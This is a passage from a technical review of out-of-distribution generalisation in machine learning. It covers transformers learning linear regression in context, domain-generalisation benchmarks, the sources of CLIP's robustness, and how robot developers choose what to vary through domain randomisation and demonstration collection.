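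Two unit vectors separated by an angle a have a squared distance of 2 − 2cos a, which is also the average squared error from using one in place of the other. If the cap ends at 120° and the true task is at 175°, the nearest task in the cap is 55° away, so the error is 0.85. The transformer trained on that cap had a low error at 175°. This was possible only because training had not led it to the ideal solution for its objective. Raventós and colleagues drew the same conclusion about their models.

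Goddard and colleagues also report that models trained on caps with half-angles of 45° or more beat the Bayesian predictor on tasks opposite the pole, which they describe as nontrivial generalisation. For narrow caps, beating this predictor is weak evidence of generalisation. At 45°, its error is about 3.3 because the task it estimates points in nearly the opposite direction to the true one, whereas always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

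### Span and the amount of variation

Even a very narrow cap contains ten tasks that span all ten dimensions. The pole is one, and tilting it slightly towards each of the nine other axes gives the other nine. Every possible task is a linear combination of these ten. The model trained on the 15° cap still did not solve the whole sphere, so training on tasks that span the space is not enough.

The wider caps add more variation, as these figures for ten dimensions show. The last column gives the lowest possible error before seeing any examples, obtained by predicting with the average task in the cap.

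| Half-angle | Share of sphere | Variance along pole axis | Variance along each other axis | Error without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.00007% | 0.00003 | 0.006 | 0.05 |
| 45° | 0.7% | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.42 |
| 90° | 50% | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.93 |
| 105° | 78% | 0.057 | 0.103 | 0.99 |
| 120° | 94% | 0.082 | 0.102 | 1.00 |
| 180° | 100% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.00 |

Tasks in the 45° cap vary almost half as much along nine axes as tasks on the full sphere, but they hardly vary along the pole axis. In the 120° cap, the variance along the pole axis is about 80% of its full-sphere value. The 120° cap also covers 94% of the sphere, so the models that generalised had missed only a small region in training, though the one furthest from the training tasks.

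The last column suggests a reason for the transition. On a 45° cap, knowing where the tasks lie cuts the initial error by more than half, so specialising lowers the training loss. On a 120° cap, the same knowledge cuts the initial error by almost nothing. This may not be the whole explanation, because in three dimensions it still cuts the initial error by about 6% on a 120° cap, yet the threshold is roughly the same.

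It is also unclear whether the threshold depends on the cap's angle, its area or the variance along the pole axis, since all three increase together. In three dimensions, the 120° cap covers 75% of the sphere and has 56% of the full variance along that axis. In ten dimensions, the 105° cap has almost the same figures. The angles of the training caps were 15° apart, which is too coarse to tell which measure matters most.

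### Tasks confined to a subspace

Span does matter when some dimensions are missing entirely. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) restricted the training inputs to a random ten-dimensional subspace of a twenty-dimensional space. The transformer failed on inputs from the full space, while least squares worked as usual. Restricting the task vectors instead gave very similar results. Goddard and colleagues suggest that their models did better because Hill and colleagues' test tasks could be orthogonal to everything in training.

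Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, calculated the error for linear attention, a simplified transformer layer that is easier to analyse. In their experiments, each training task came from one of two five-dimensional subspaces of a twenty-dimensional space. Given enough examples in the input, the model could still solve tasks that combined the two subspaces, and so could a small GPT-2-style transformer.

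If a test subspace is instead tilted out of the ten-dimensional span by an angle θ, the error with unlimited examples is

q sin²θ + σ²,

where q is the dimension of the span and σ² is the noise variance. The trained layer in effect projects its estimate of the task onto the span and discards the rest. Tasks in this model have an average squared length of q, so with q = 10 a tilt of 30° adds an error of 2.5. At 90° the added error is 10, the same as from always predicting zero. The GPT-2-style model's error approached the same values.

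Kwon and colleagues conclude that apparent out-of-distribution success occurs because the test tasks lie within the span of the training tasks. Within their model this is right, but their theorem assumes unlimited examples in each input. With a limited number, the amount of variation along each axis also matters. After unlimited training, linear attention recovers roughly a fraction

λ / (λ + s)

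of a task's component along an axis, where λ is the average squared component along that axis in training. The constant s is the average squared length of the tasks plus the noise variance, divided by the number of examples in the input. This ratio is below 1 because an estimate from a few examples is noisy, and the layer learns to shrink it most along the axes where tasks rarely had a large component.

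For unit-length tasks and 50 noiseless examples, s is 0.02. The 15° cap, the 45° cap and half the sphere all have the same span, but a layer trained on the 15° cap would recover only about 23% of a task's component on the axes perpendicular to the pole. Training on the 45° cap raises this to 70%, and training on half the sphere raises it to 83%.

*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives the full error of linear attention when the number of training tasks and the amount of training data are also limited. Part of this error measures the mismatch between the variances of training and test tasks along each axis. A simpler version of this measure is the average ratio of test variance to training variance, the same ratio that determined the extra error in the two-input regression.

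Letey and colleagues also trained a two-layer nonlinear transformer on twenty-dimensional tasks and tested it on many other task distributions. The rank correlation with the test error was 0.99 for their full measure and 0.96 for the simple ratio. This is more direct evidence than the cap experiment that the amount of variation matters, because they changed the balance between axes without removing a whole region of tasks. In the linear theory, adding training tasks can increase the error if the test tasks lie along an axis on which the training tasks varied little.

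However, linear attention cannot explain the 120° threshold. In the form that Kwon and colleagues analyse, reversing the sign of every label reverses the prediction. A layer that can solve w can therefore solve −w equally well, and training on half the sphere is equivalent to training on all of it. Even after training on a narrow cap, such a layer would do well in the region opposite the pole. The full transformers did poorly in that region until the cap reached about 120°, so they must have learned something about the training tasks that these variances do not capture.

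### Tasks of a different length

The cap experiments change a task's direction and keep its length fixed at 1. In a separate test, Goddard and colleagues kept the same cap of directions and changed the length, which they call the radius. Models trained at radius 1 with half-angles of about 45° or more also solved tasks with smaller radii. The half-angle needed to solve tasks in new directions was much larger, at 120°.

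Goddard and colleagues claim this success only for radii below 1. Least squares has no such limit, because doubling w doubles every label and every prediction, but a network's performance can differ between shorter and longer tasks. When the half-angle is above 90°, every shorter task in the test is an average of some training tasks, so solving it requires only interpolation. This doesn't extend to longer tasks, because an average of unit vectors cannot be longer than 1.

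At 45°, even some of the shorter tasks lie outside these averages. Every training task has a component of at least 0.71 along the pole axis, while a task of radius 0.5 has at most 0.5, so the models had to extrapolate to solve it. But shorter tasks are easier in absolute terms because their labels are smaller. A model that always predicts zero has a squared error of only 0.01 at radius 0.1.

### Evidence from language models

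The difficulty with new tasks extends beyond linear functions. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a GPT-2 model on mathematical functions absent from its training data and found that it may struggle to learn them in context.

Yan and colleagues found that a single small transformer can contain both a specialised solution for common training tasks and a general one for new tasks. The two solutions use nearly perpendicular sets of directions in the network's internal activations. In an experiment with biased dice, suppressing the directions that supported new tasks removed about 96% of the benefit of context on new dice, but only 4% on the common ones.

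They then examined 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The familiar tasks were word problems such as finding antonyms or translating into French, and the new tasks altered the question or the answer in an unnatural way. As the models saw more examples of a familiar task, their activations moved towards a characteristic direction for that task. On the new tasks, the activations stayed nearly perpendicular to the familiar directions. One model, Gemma-3-4B, was an exception.

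This resembles the geometry of the small transformers, but Yan and colleagues observed the language models without intervening on their activations. They also did not vary the training data, so the result does not show how varied a language model's training tasks need to be. A cap experiment with language would first require a way to measure how similar two tasks are. In linear regression, the angle between task vectors works as this measure, but Goddard and colleagues note that it is less clear what could be used elsewhere.

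## Image classifiers trained on web-scale data

Images also lack an exact measure of similarity, but people can sort them by style or source. Many benchmarks therefore train a classifier on several styles and test it on another. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight specialised methods on the seven datasets of the DomainBed suite, using 45,900 trained networks. With settings chosen on held-out training data, ERM's average accuracy was 67.0%. The best specialised method, CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments, averaged 67.2%. IRM averaged 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. Even with settings chosen on test data, no method's average was more than one point above ERM's.

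ERM did well partly because of how Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained it. On the photographic datasets, they fine-tuned a large pretrained network and randomly cropped, recoloured and sometimes greyscaled the training images. This augmentation varies chosen properties of the images. They describe it as removing features, since a network cannot rely on a colour that keeps changing. They also ask why a network that has seen only photographs should be able to classify cartoons, and point out that the easiest practical solution would be to collect and label a few cartoons.

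*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) hypothesises that the specialised methods' penalties raise the training error, which hurts accuracy everywhere. It proposes minimising the penalty only among solutions that already minimise the training loss. A strict version of this would fail on the coloured digits, where the colour rule has the lower training error. Another possibility is that the penalties do produce invariance, but only across the training environments, as happened with most of the networks that Galstyan and colleagues examined.

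### Diversity shift and correlation shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) suggests that benchmarks mix two kinds of shift, and that most methods help with at most one. Diversity shift occurs when new features appear, such as an unfamiliar drawing style. Correlation shift occurs when the features stay the same but their relation to the label changes, as with colour in Colored MNIST.

Let z be the features that don't determine the label, with density p in training and q at test time. S is the set of values of z that only one of the two distributions can produce, and T is the set that both can produce. Then

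diversity shift = ½ ∫ₛ |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫ₜ √(p(z)q(z)) × Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz.

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. On the coloured digits, red and green each appear on half the training images and half the test images, so there is no diversity shift. Colour agrees with the label on 85% of the pooled training images and 10% of the test images. The probability of each label given the colour therefore changes by 0.75, and the correlation shift is 0.75.

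If all the training forks are steel and all the test forks are wooden, the diversity shift is 1. It would also be 1 if the test forks were ink sketches, so the measure detects missing coverage but not how different the test images are. It also doesn't detect very thin coverage. Suppose sketches make up 0.1% of the training images and 99.9% of the test images, and style has the same relation to the label in both sets. Both measures are then zero, although a network might have seen too few sketches to learn from.

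Ye and colleagues estimate the two quantities on real data by training a network to predict which environment an image came from, then comparing the densities of the network's features.

| Dataset | What changes | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from photos to quick drawings | 0.43 | 0.08 |
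| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and label | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | Link between gender and hair colour | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | Link between background and object | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-R | Photos in training, artistic renditions at test time | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Test set collected again by a similar procedure | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The estimates for the artificial datasets are as expected, but some of the others are hard to believe. ImageNet-R replaces photographs with art, yet its estimated diversity shift is far lower than that of PACS. ImageNet-V2 looks almost the same as the original test set, yet its estimated correlation shift is nearly as large as that of Colored MNIST. ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per class, so the estimated densities for each class may be very noisy. With other network architectures, some estimates for PACS exceeded the theoretical maximum of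 1, and one reached 2.68.

Ye and colleagues then compared ERM with 15 specialised methods. A method gained a point for each dataset where its accuracy was above ERM's error bar and lost a point for each where it was below. Three methods outscored ERM on the four datasets dominated by diversity shift, but all three scored below it on the three dominated by correlation shift. V-REx and group DRO showed the opposite pattern, and no method outscored ERM on both groups of datasets.

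This helps explain the DomainBed averages, because Colored MNIST is the only dataset in the suite that Ye and colleagues found to be dominated by correlation shift. But the scoring exaggerates small differences. ERM's error bar on PACS was 0.0, so an accuracy of 81.6% counted as a win over 81.5%. V-REx and group DRO got their positive scores entirely from Colored MNIST, with settings chosen on test data. On the more realistic CelebA and NICO, neither differed from ERM by more than the error bar.

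### The source of CLIP's robustness

While specialised methods were struggling to beat ERM, changing the training data brought much larger gains. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, each of which outputs a vector. Its contrastive training objective pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify an image, a user compares its vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no further training on labelled examples.

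CLIP is usually compared with networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled images, mostly photographs, in 1,000 classes. Most of these networks lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, whereas CLIP loses about 6. CLIP also does much better on ImageNet-R and on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of the same classes.

A network that is more accurate on ImageNet usually also does better on the shifted test sets. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, therefore measure effective robustness,

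accuracy on the shifted set − β(accuracy on ImageNet),

where β is a curve fitted to ordinary ImageNet networks. A positive value means that a model does better under the shift than its ImageNet accuracy would predict. They tested five possible causes of CLIP's advantage:

- **Captions during training.** They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained one network on the captions and another on the class labels. The two followed roughly the same trend, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.
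- **Text at test time.** They tried over a hundred combinations of phrases and class names. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect.
- **The contrastive objective.** Networks trained on ImageNet with several contrastive objectives had little or no effective robustness.
- **The number of images.** Earlier studies had found that training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.
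- **The choice of images.** Networks trained on photos from the website Flickr were consistently more robust than those trained on ImageNet.

For the last test, Fang and colleagues used a collection of about 15 million Flickr images. CLIP training on the images and captions gave 37.9% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% on the shifted sets. They then trained a network on the images alone and fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose captions contained the name of exactly one class. Without a language model, this network still scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets.

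The experiments are good evidence that the training distribution is the main cause, but they don't show which property of the distribution matters. A network trained on a large and varied collection might learn general features that carry over to unseen styles. Or the web data might include the test styles, in which case ImageNet-Sketch is out of distribution for a network trained on ImageNet but not for CLIP.

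### Removing images that resemble the test set

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched for test images in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images used to train open versions of CLIP, in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They found near duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had duplicates in LAION-400M, but only 35% of those with no similar counterpart. This correlation alone does not prove that the similar images helped, since unusual sketches may also be harder to recognise.

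They therefore removed the similar images and trained CLIP again from scratch. They started with about 200 million deduplicated LAION images and added ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they found the closest ImageNet image and deleted every LAION image that was closer to the test image. They measured similarity as the cosine between image vectors from an existing CLIP model. The remaining data were no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

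| Images removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

A network trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP would be expected to score only about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's advantage over such a network was about 36 points before close matches to the test images were removed from its training data, and 31 points afterwards. The close matches account for only about a seventh of the advantage, which rules out memorised test images as the main explanation.

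Mayilvahanan and colleagues took this as a sign that CLIP learns more general features from a large and diverse dataset. That interpretation fits less well with another of their experiments, in which CLIP roughly matched its original accuracy when trained on only the 100 million LAION images most similar to six benchmarks. Reaching that accuracy did not require the images least like the benchmarks, which presumably added a good deal of variety.

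The removal also left many other sketches in the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, the procedure deleted similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of other animals and objects. The authors acknowledged this and did not claim to have measured performance on an unseen style.

### Removing whole styles

Some of the same researchers then did remove a whole style. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) divides images into natural images and renditions. Natural images, mostly photographs, keep fine texture, while renditions such as sketches, paintings and graphics simplify or flatten it. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used 13,000 of them to train classifiers to sort the rest. To keep each set clean, they accepted only images the classifiers could assign with about 98% precision. This gave 57 million natural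 images and 16 million renditions, and left out a large ambiguous group.

By the same strict standard, at least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier removal, or about 12 million, were renditions. The earlier procedure had deleted only about a quarter of the clearest renditions. It reduced the number of training images close to the test images but left the style well represented.

In the new experiment, every training set contained 57 million images. The table gives average percentage accuracies on test sets from which the researchers had removed images of the wrong style.

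| Training data | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million natural images, 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

On most rendition test sets, CLIP trained on natural images alone was about 40% as accurate as CLIP trained on the same number of random LAION images. This ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so over that range adding natural images did not make up for the missing styles. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. Since the training set stayed the same size, the gain came from the change of images.

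For renditions, then, most of CLIP's robustness depends on having seen renditions. General features still play a part. The rendition test sets have at least 200 classes, so 17.8% is far above chance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also added growing numbers of renditions to fixed sets of natural images. The more natural images a model had, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Photographs seem to teach features that a moderate number of renditions can adapt to a new style. (The paper is inconsistent about the best mixture. The text recommends between one and three natural images per rendition, and a figure caption reverses the ratio.)

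Neither removal experiment shows whether CLIP can combine a familiar object with a familiar style. A model might learn to recognise sketches of dogs from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats, or it might need sketches of dogs. Testing this would require removing every sketch of certain objects while keeping the other sketches. The second experiment also did not control which objects appeared in the two sets. If some objects are common in renditions but rare in photographs, including renditions adds new objects as well as a new style.

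It is also unclear why CLIP is robust to changes within photography. On photographs with unusual viewpoints, backgrounds or other difficulties, CLIP trained only on natural images was as robust as CLIP trained on the full mixture. This could be because it learned general features, but its 57 million training photographs probably included many unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, which nobody removed. The experiments also used a fairly small version of CLIP and at most a seventh as many images as OpenAI did. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the results to hold for larger datasets because the ratio was so stable.

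Older benchmarks have a similar contamination problem. Of 1,000 images from the part of DomainNet meant for real photographs, 111 were renditions, and of 1,000 of its paintings, 101 were natural images. CLIP trained only on natural images scored 22.0% on the original rendition test sets, about four points higher than on the cleaned ones.

### Fine-tuned models and DomainBed-OOP

Many recent methods start from CLIP and fine-tune it on a benchmark's training environments, so their scores may depend on what CLIP had already learned. To test this, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, split the test images of five DomainBed datasets. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for each image and its correct label. They discarded images below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above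 0.4, where the image often contained the label as text. Of the remaining images, those above 0.21 went into DomainBed-IP ("in-pretraining") and the rest into DomainBed-OOP ("out-of-pretraining").

The table gives average accuracies in per cent. The upper bound comes from a model that also trained on images from the test environment.

| Method | DomainBed-IP | DomainBed-OOP |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
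| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| MIRO + MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Upper bound | 91.0 | 75.8 |

The two best entries, CLIPood and the combination of MIRO and MPA, both limit how far fine-tuning moves the model from its pretrained state and average the model's weights. ERM has no such limit, and it lowered CLIP's accuracy on both parts.

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretraining and fail to learn new general features. The table only partly supports this. Compared with CLIP without fine-tuning, CLIPood scored 5.7 points higher on DomainBed-IP and 9.0 points higher on DomainBed-OOP. Some of the larger gain is expected, because the split places images that CLIP handles badly in DomainBed-OOP, but the gain still suggests that the model learned something useful about them from fine-tuning.

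The names of the two parts are also misleading. A low score shows that CLIP did not match an image to its label, but similar images may still have been in its training data. Teterwak and colleagues measured each test image's similarity to the nearest image in LAION-400M and found that it only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning. Seeing similar images in pretraining therefore does not guarantee that the model learned to label them.

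Some images in DomainBed-OOP are inherently harder to classify, often because the labelled object is small or surrounded by other things. Even the upper bound is 15 points lower there than on DomainBed-IP. Much of CLIPood's remaining gap comes from Terra Incognita, the wildlife dataset, where it scores 19.9% on the poorly aligned images, against an upper bound of 83.2%. Without that dataset, CLIPood averages 0.4 points below the upper bound on DomainBed-IP and 7.6 points below it on DomainBed-OOP.

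## Robot training: choosing which factors to vary and how widely

The image studies had to sort existing pictures by style, but robot developers can often set an axis of variation directly, for example by changing the friction value in a simulator or raising a real table by five centimetres. Roboticists call these axes "factors". Developers still have to choose which factors to vary, how widely and in which combinations, because they can't record every possibility.

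### Domain randomisation

A robot's policy is the program that turns its sensor readings into movements. Learning a policy by trial and error takes a huge number of attempts, some of which would damage a real robot, so developers often train in simulation. But no simulator matches reality exactly. Domain randomisation varies the simulator's settings between training episodes, in the hope that the real world will fall within the range of variation.

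In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) used this approach to train a drone with a single ordinary camera to avoid collisions. They used no real images, training it in nine simulated hallways with random wall textures, lighting and furniture. The drone then flew an average of 27 metres between collisions in one university building and 14 metres in another.

To test the randomisation separately, they trained networks to mark free space in images and tested them on 620 real images from the same two buildings. Training with random textures and lighting gave better results than training with fixed ones in the same nine hallways. The randomised images, though crude, also gave better results than realistic images with little variation, which came from a 3D reconstruction of a hallway in one of the test buildings.

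The drone could also fly up a staircase, although it had never trained on stairs. But it crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway behind it. Training had included glass among the random wall textures, but never a reflective door.

### Widening the ranges automatically

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, describe OpenAI's work with a five-fingered robot hand. The hand first had to turn a block to requested orientations, and later to solve a Rubik's cube. (Ordinary software worked out which moves would solve the cube, and the policy only had to carry them out.) In earlier work, OpenAI's researchers had spent months choosing the ranges by hand. Their new procedure, automatic domain randomisation, sets them during training:

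1. Start with a single value for each parameter, such as friction or cube size, based on measurements of the real hand.
2. Pick one parameter at random and fix it at the lower or upper end of its current range. Draw the others at random from their own ranges.
3. Run the policy in this environment and record how well it does.
4. Once there are enough results for that end of the range, average them. If the average is above a high threshold, move that end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move it inwards.
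5. Repeat, while continuing to train the policy on environments drawn from the current ranges.

By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² and the width of the Rubik's cube from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. Gravity in the laboratory is always about 9.8 m/s², so the aim was clearly not to match the variation the robot would meet in use.

The table shows results for the block. The score is the average number of successive goals reached, up to 50. Widths are geometric averages over all parameters, relative to the widest ranges that the policy trained on manual ranges could handle.

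| Training ranges | Relative width | Score in simulation | Score on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | 0.6 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 1.2 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 1.6 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, XL | 1.9 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, XXL | 2.1 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The policies with wider automatic ranges also trained for longer, so the table exaggerates the effect of width. The fairest comparison is between the manual and large ranges, since both policies trained for just under 14 days with the same computing power. The policy trained with the large ranges scored about five times as high on the real hand, although each average comes from only ten trials.

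The simulated test drew environments from roughly the manual ranges, so it was close to an i.i.d. test for the manual policy. That policy scored slightly higher than the large one in simulation, so a developer relying on this test would have chosen the wrong policy.

An older policy trained on manual ranges had averaged 18.8 on the real hand, but it averaged only 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues reran it after changes to the hardware and simulation. The older ranges seem to have suited one particular version of the equipment.

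The hand's vision system also needed randomisation. Without it, the system's estimate of the Rubik's cube's orientation was off by 4° on simulated images and by 129° on real ones, which is about as bad as guessing at random. With it, the errors were 6.5° on simulated images and 7.8° on real ones.

On the Rubik's cube, the policy trained on manual ranges averaged 1.8 moves, and the best policy trained on automatic ranges averaged 26.8. Solving a fully scrambled cube required 43 moves, which the best policy completed in two of ten trials. Those trials used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the average fell to 12.8 moves and no trial reached 43.

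Training the policy took about 13,000 years of simulated experience and several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. Starting with wide ranges would not have saved time. In a separate experiment with the block, Akkaya and colleagues held the ranges fixed throughout training and found that the wider the ranges were, the more slowly policies learned. Widening the ranges gradually produced high scores sooner than any of the fixed ranges.

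### When wider ranges make a policy worse

Suppose the highest safe speed in a bend is proportional to the square root of the road's friction. A policy that can't tell how slippery the road is, and must never slide, has to drive slowly enough for the worst surface in its training range. If that surface has half the normal friction, the policy can drive at only 71% of the safe speed on a normal road, and if it has a tenth, only 32%. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) describes this trade-off in racing, where more randomisation makes a policy more robust but also more conservative.

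A policy with memory, like the one that controlled OpenAI's robot hand, can partly avoid the problem by inferring its current conditions. Akkaya and colleagues could tell from the state of the policy's memory, with over 80% accuracy, whether the simulated cube was larger or smaller than average. In simulation, the policy also took about 1.6 seconds longer to turn the cube over the first time than later in the trial. This ability to adjust may explain why the policy benefited from such wide ranges.

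Recent guidance therefore favours targeted variation. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) write in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* that effective randomisation typically requires a base simulation as close as possible to the real robot, and ranges that balance how well the policy generalises against how well it performs.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) similarly advises developers to measure a robot's important properties first, then randomise what remains uncertain. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses one way to do this, fitting the randomisation ranges to data already recorded on the real robot. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a range containing the true value helps little if training almost never samples near that value.

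Some combinations of values are physically impossible. Static friction, which resists the start of sliding, can't be lower than the friction during sliding. Standard software draws the two independently and then lowers the sliding friction if it exceeds the static friction, so the two are equal too often. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) instead draws the sliding friction first and then a static friction at least as high. The same project found no clear benefit on the real robot from randomising the strength of the motors' responses, so adding a factor doesn't always help.

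### More environments or more demonstrations

Many real-world projects use imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy human demonstrations. Developers must decide whether to record more demonstrations in the same place or in new ones. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared these options using over 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials on real robots.

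In the main experiment, people used hand-held grippers to pour water from a bottle or place a computer mouse on its pad. The researchers used 32 environments for each task, with a different bottle or mouse in each, and collected up to 120 demonstrations per environment. They trained policies on subsets of this data and tested them in eight new environments with two new objects in each.

The gap between a policy's score and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power of the number of environment-object pairs. Adding demonstrations of the same pairs stopped helping at about 50 per pair, or about 400 demonstrations for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. Recording several objects in each environment helped when there were few environments, but made almost no difference with 16.

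Lin and colleagues therefore recommend 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each. They tested this on the two original tasks and two new ones, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Success rates in new environments with new objects were between 85% and 92.5%. Four people collected all the data for the new tasks in one afternoon. But the policy for the mouse task scored about 0.93 out of 1 with 32 pairs, and the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs.

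Varied data alone were not enough. The pouring policy scored 0.90 when its image network had been pretrained on other images, but 0.03 when the network was trained from scratch. Lin and colleagues also found that a policy's error on held-out demonstrations often didn't correlate with its performance on the robot.

This approach doesn't require a list of factors, because lighting, backgrounds and clutter all change from one real room to the next. But it doesn't show which of them matter, so it can't help a developer who has only one kitchen and wants to know what to rearrange.

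### Which combinations to record

Five factors with four possible values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Varying one factor at a time from a base setting takes 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 settings. At ten demonstrations per setting, this reduces the number of demonstrations from 10,240 to 160, but the policy then has to combine values that never appeared together in training.

*Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) studied several ways of choosing the settings. The counts below are for five factors with four values each.

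| Strategy | Method | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Record every combination | 1,024 |
| L | Change one factor from the base setting, then change it back | 16 |
| Stair | Change one factor at a time and keep each change | 16 |
| Diagonal | Change all the factors at once to values not used before | 4 |

The L and Stair strategies both cover 7 of the 16 combinations for any two factors. Stair also includes settings where several factors differ from the base at once. In simulations with five factors, Stair was the only one of the three low-effort strategies that did substantially better than choosing combinations at random.

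For their main real-world experiment, Gao and colleagues taught a robot arm to put a fork into a container in an office kitchen. They varied five factors: the type of fork, its position, the type of container, the height of the table and the table's texture. Each dataset had 160 demonstrations. They first tested policies on the 90 combinations that changed two factors and were missing from the L data.

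| Training data | Unseen pairs completed |
|---|---|
| L, plus an existing robot dataset | 59 of 90 |
| L alone | 28 of 90 |
| Base setting only, plus the existing dataset | 22 of 90 |

The existing dataset, BridgeData V2, contains demonstrations from other robot environments. Neither this broad data nor the factor-by-factor data worked well without the other.

Success also depended on which two factors changed. With both datasets, the policy completed 8 of 9 unseen combinations of fork type and table texture, but only 2 of 9 combinations of fork position and table height. Gao and colleagues suggest that position and height both change how the arm has to move, so a new combination may require an unfamiliar grasp. A new texture mostly changes the image and leaves the movement the same. Recording the nine missing combinations of position and height would raise the total from 16 settings to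 25, still far fewer than 1,024.

Gao and colleagues then tested the robot in two new kitchens with different countertops, lighting and clutter. A policy trained on Stair data and the existing dataset succeeded in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 24 for L and 1 for data from the base setting only. Without the existing dataset, the Stair policy failed every trial and the L policy succeeded in 11.

More recent projects choose combinations in stages. In *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) group the factors by object, action and environment. They begin with a diagonal set of combinations, such as four pairings of surface and shape, then use the policy's successes and failures to guide further collection. They report that this strategy improved performance by more than 45% with five to ten times fewer demonstrations.

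Instructions can also combine familiar parts in new ways. *Scale Up Strategically* (2026) finds that pretrained robot policies are biased towards some parts of an instruction, and collects more demonstrations for the underrepresented parts. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) notes that a new instruction also changes the scene and the movements required. Its analysis suggests that separate policy modules for each stage of a task can reduce the problem.

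### Measuring how much each factor's data help

*Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (Zha, Badithela and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for deciding how many demonstrations to record for each factor. Majumdar, a co-author, advised developers to vary as many relevant axes as they can, and the method helps them divide a limited budget between those axes.

Suppose a dataset has 30 demonstrations for each of five factors, including lighting. The developer removes all the lighting demonstrations and trains a policy on the rest, then trains three more policies with 10, 20 and 30 of them put back. Each policy gets a success rate in test environments that differ from the training data. The developer fits the curve

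success rate = 1 − a(n + n₀)ᵇ,

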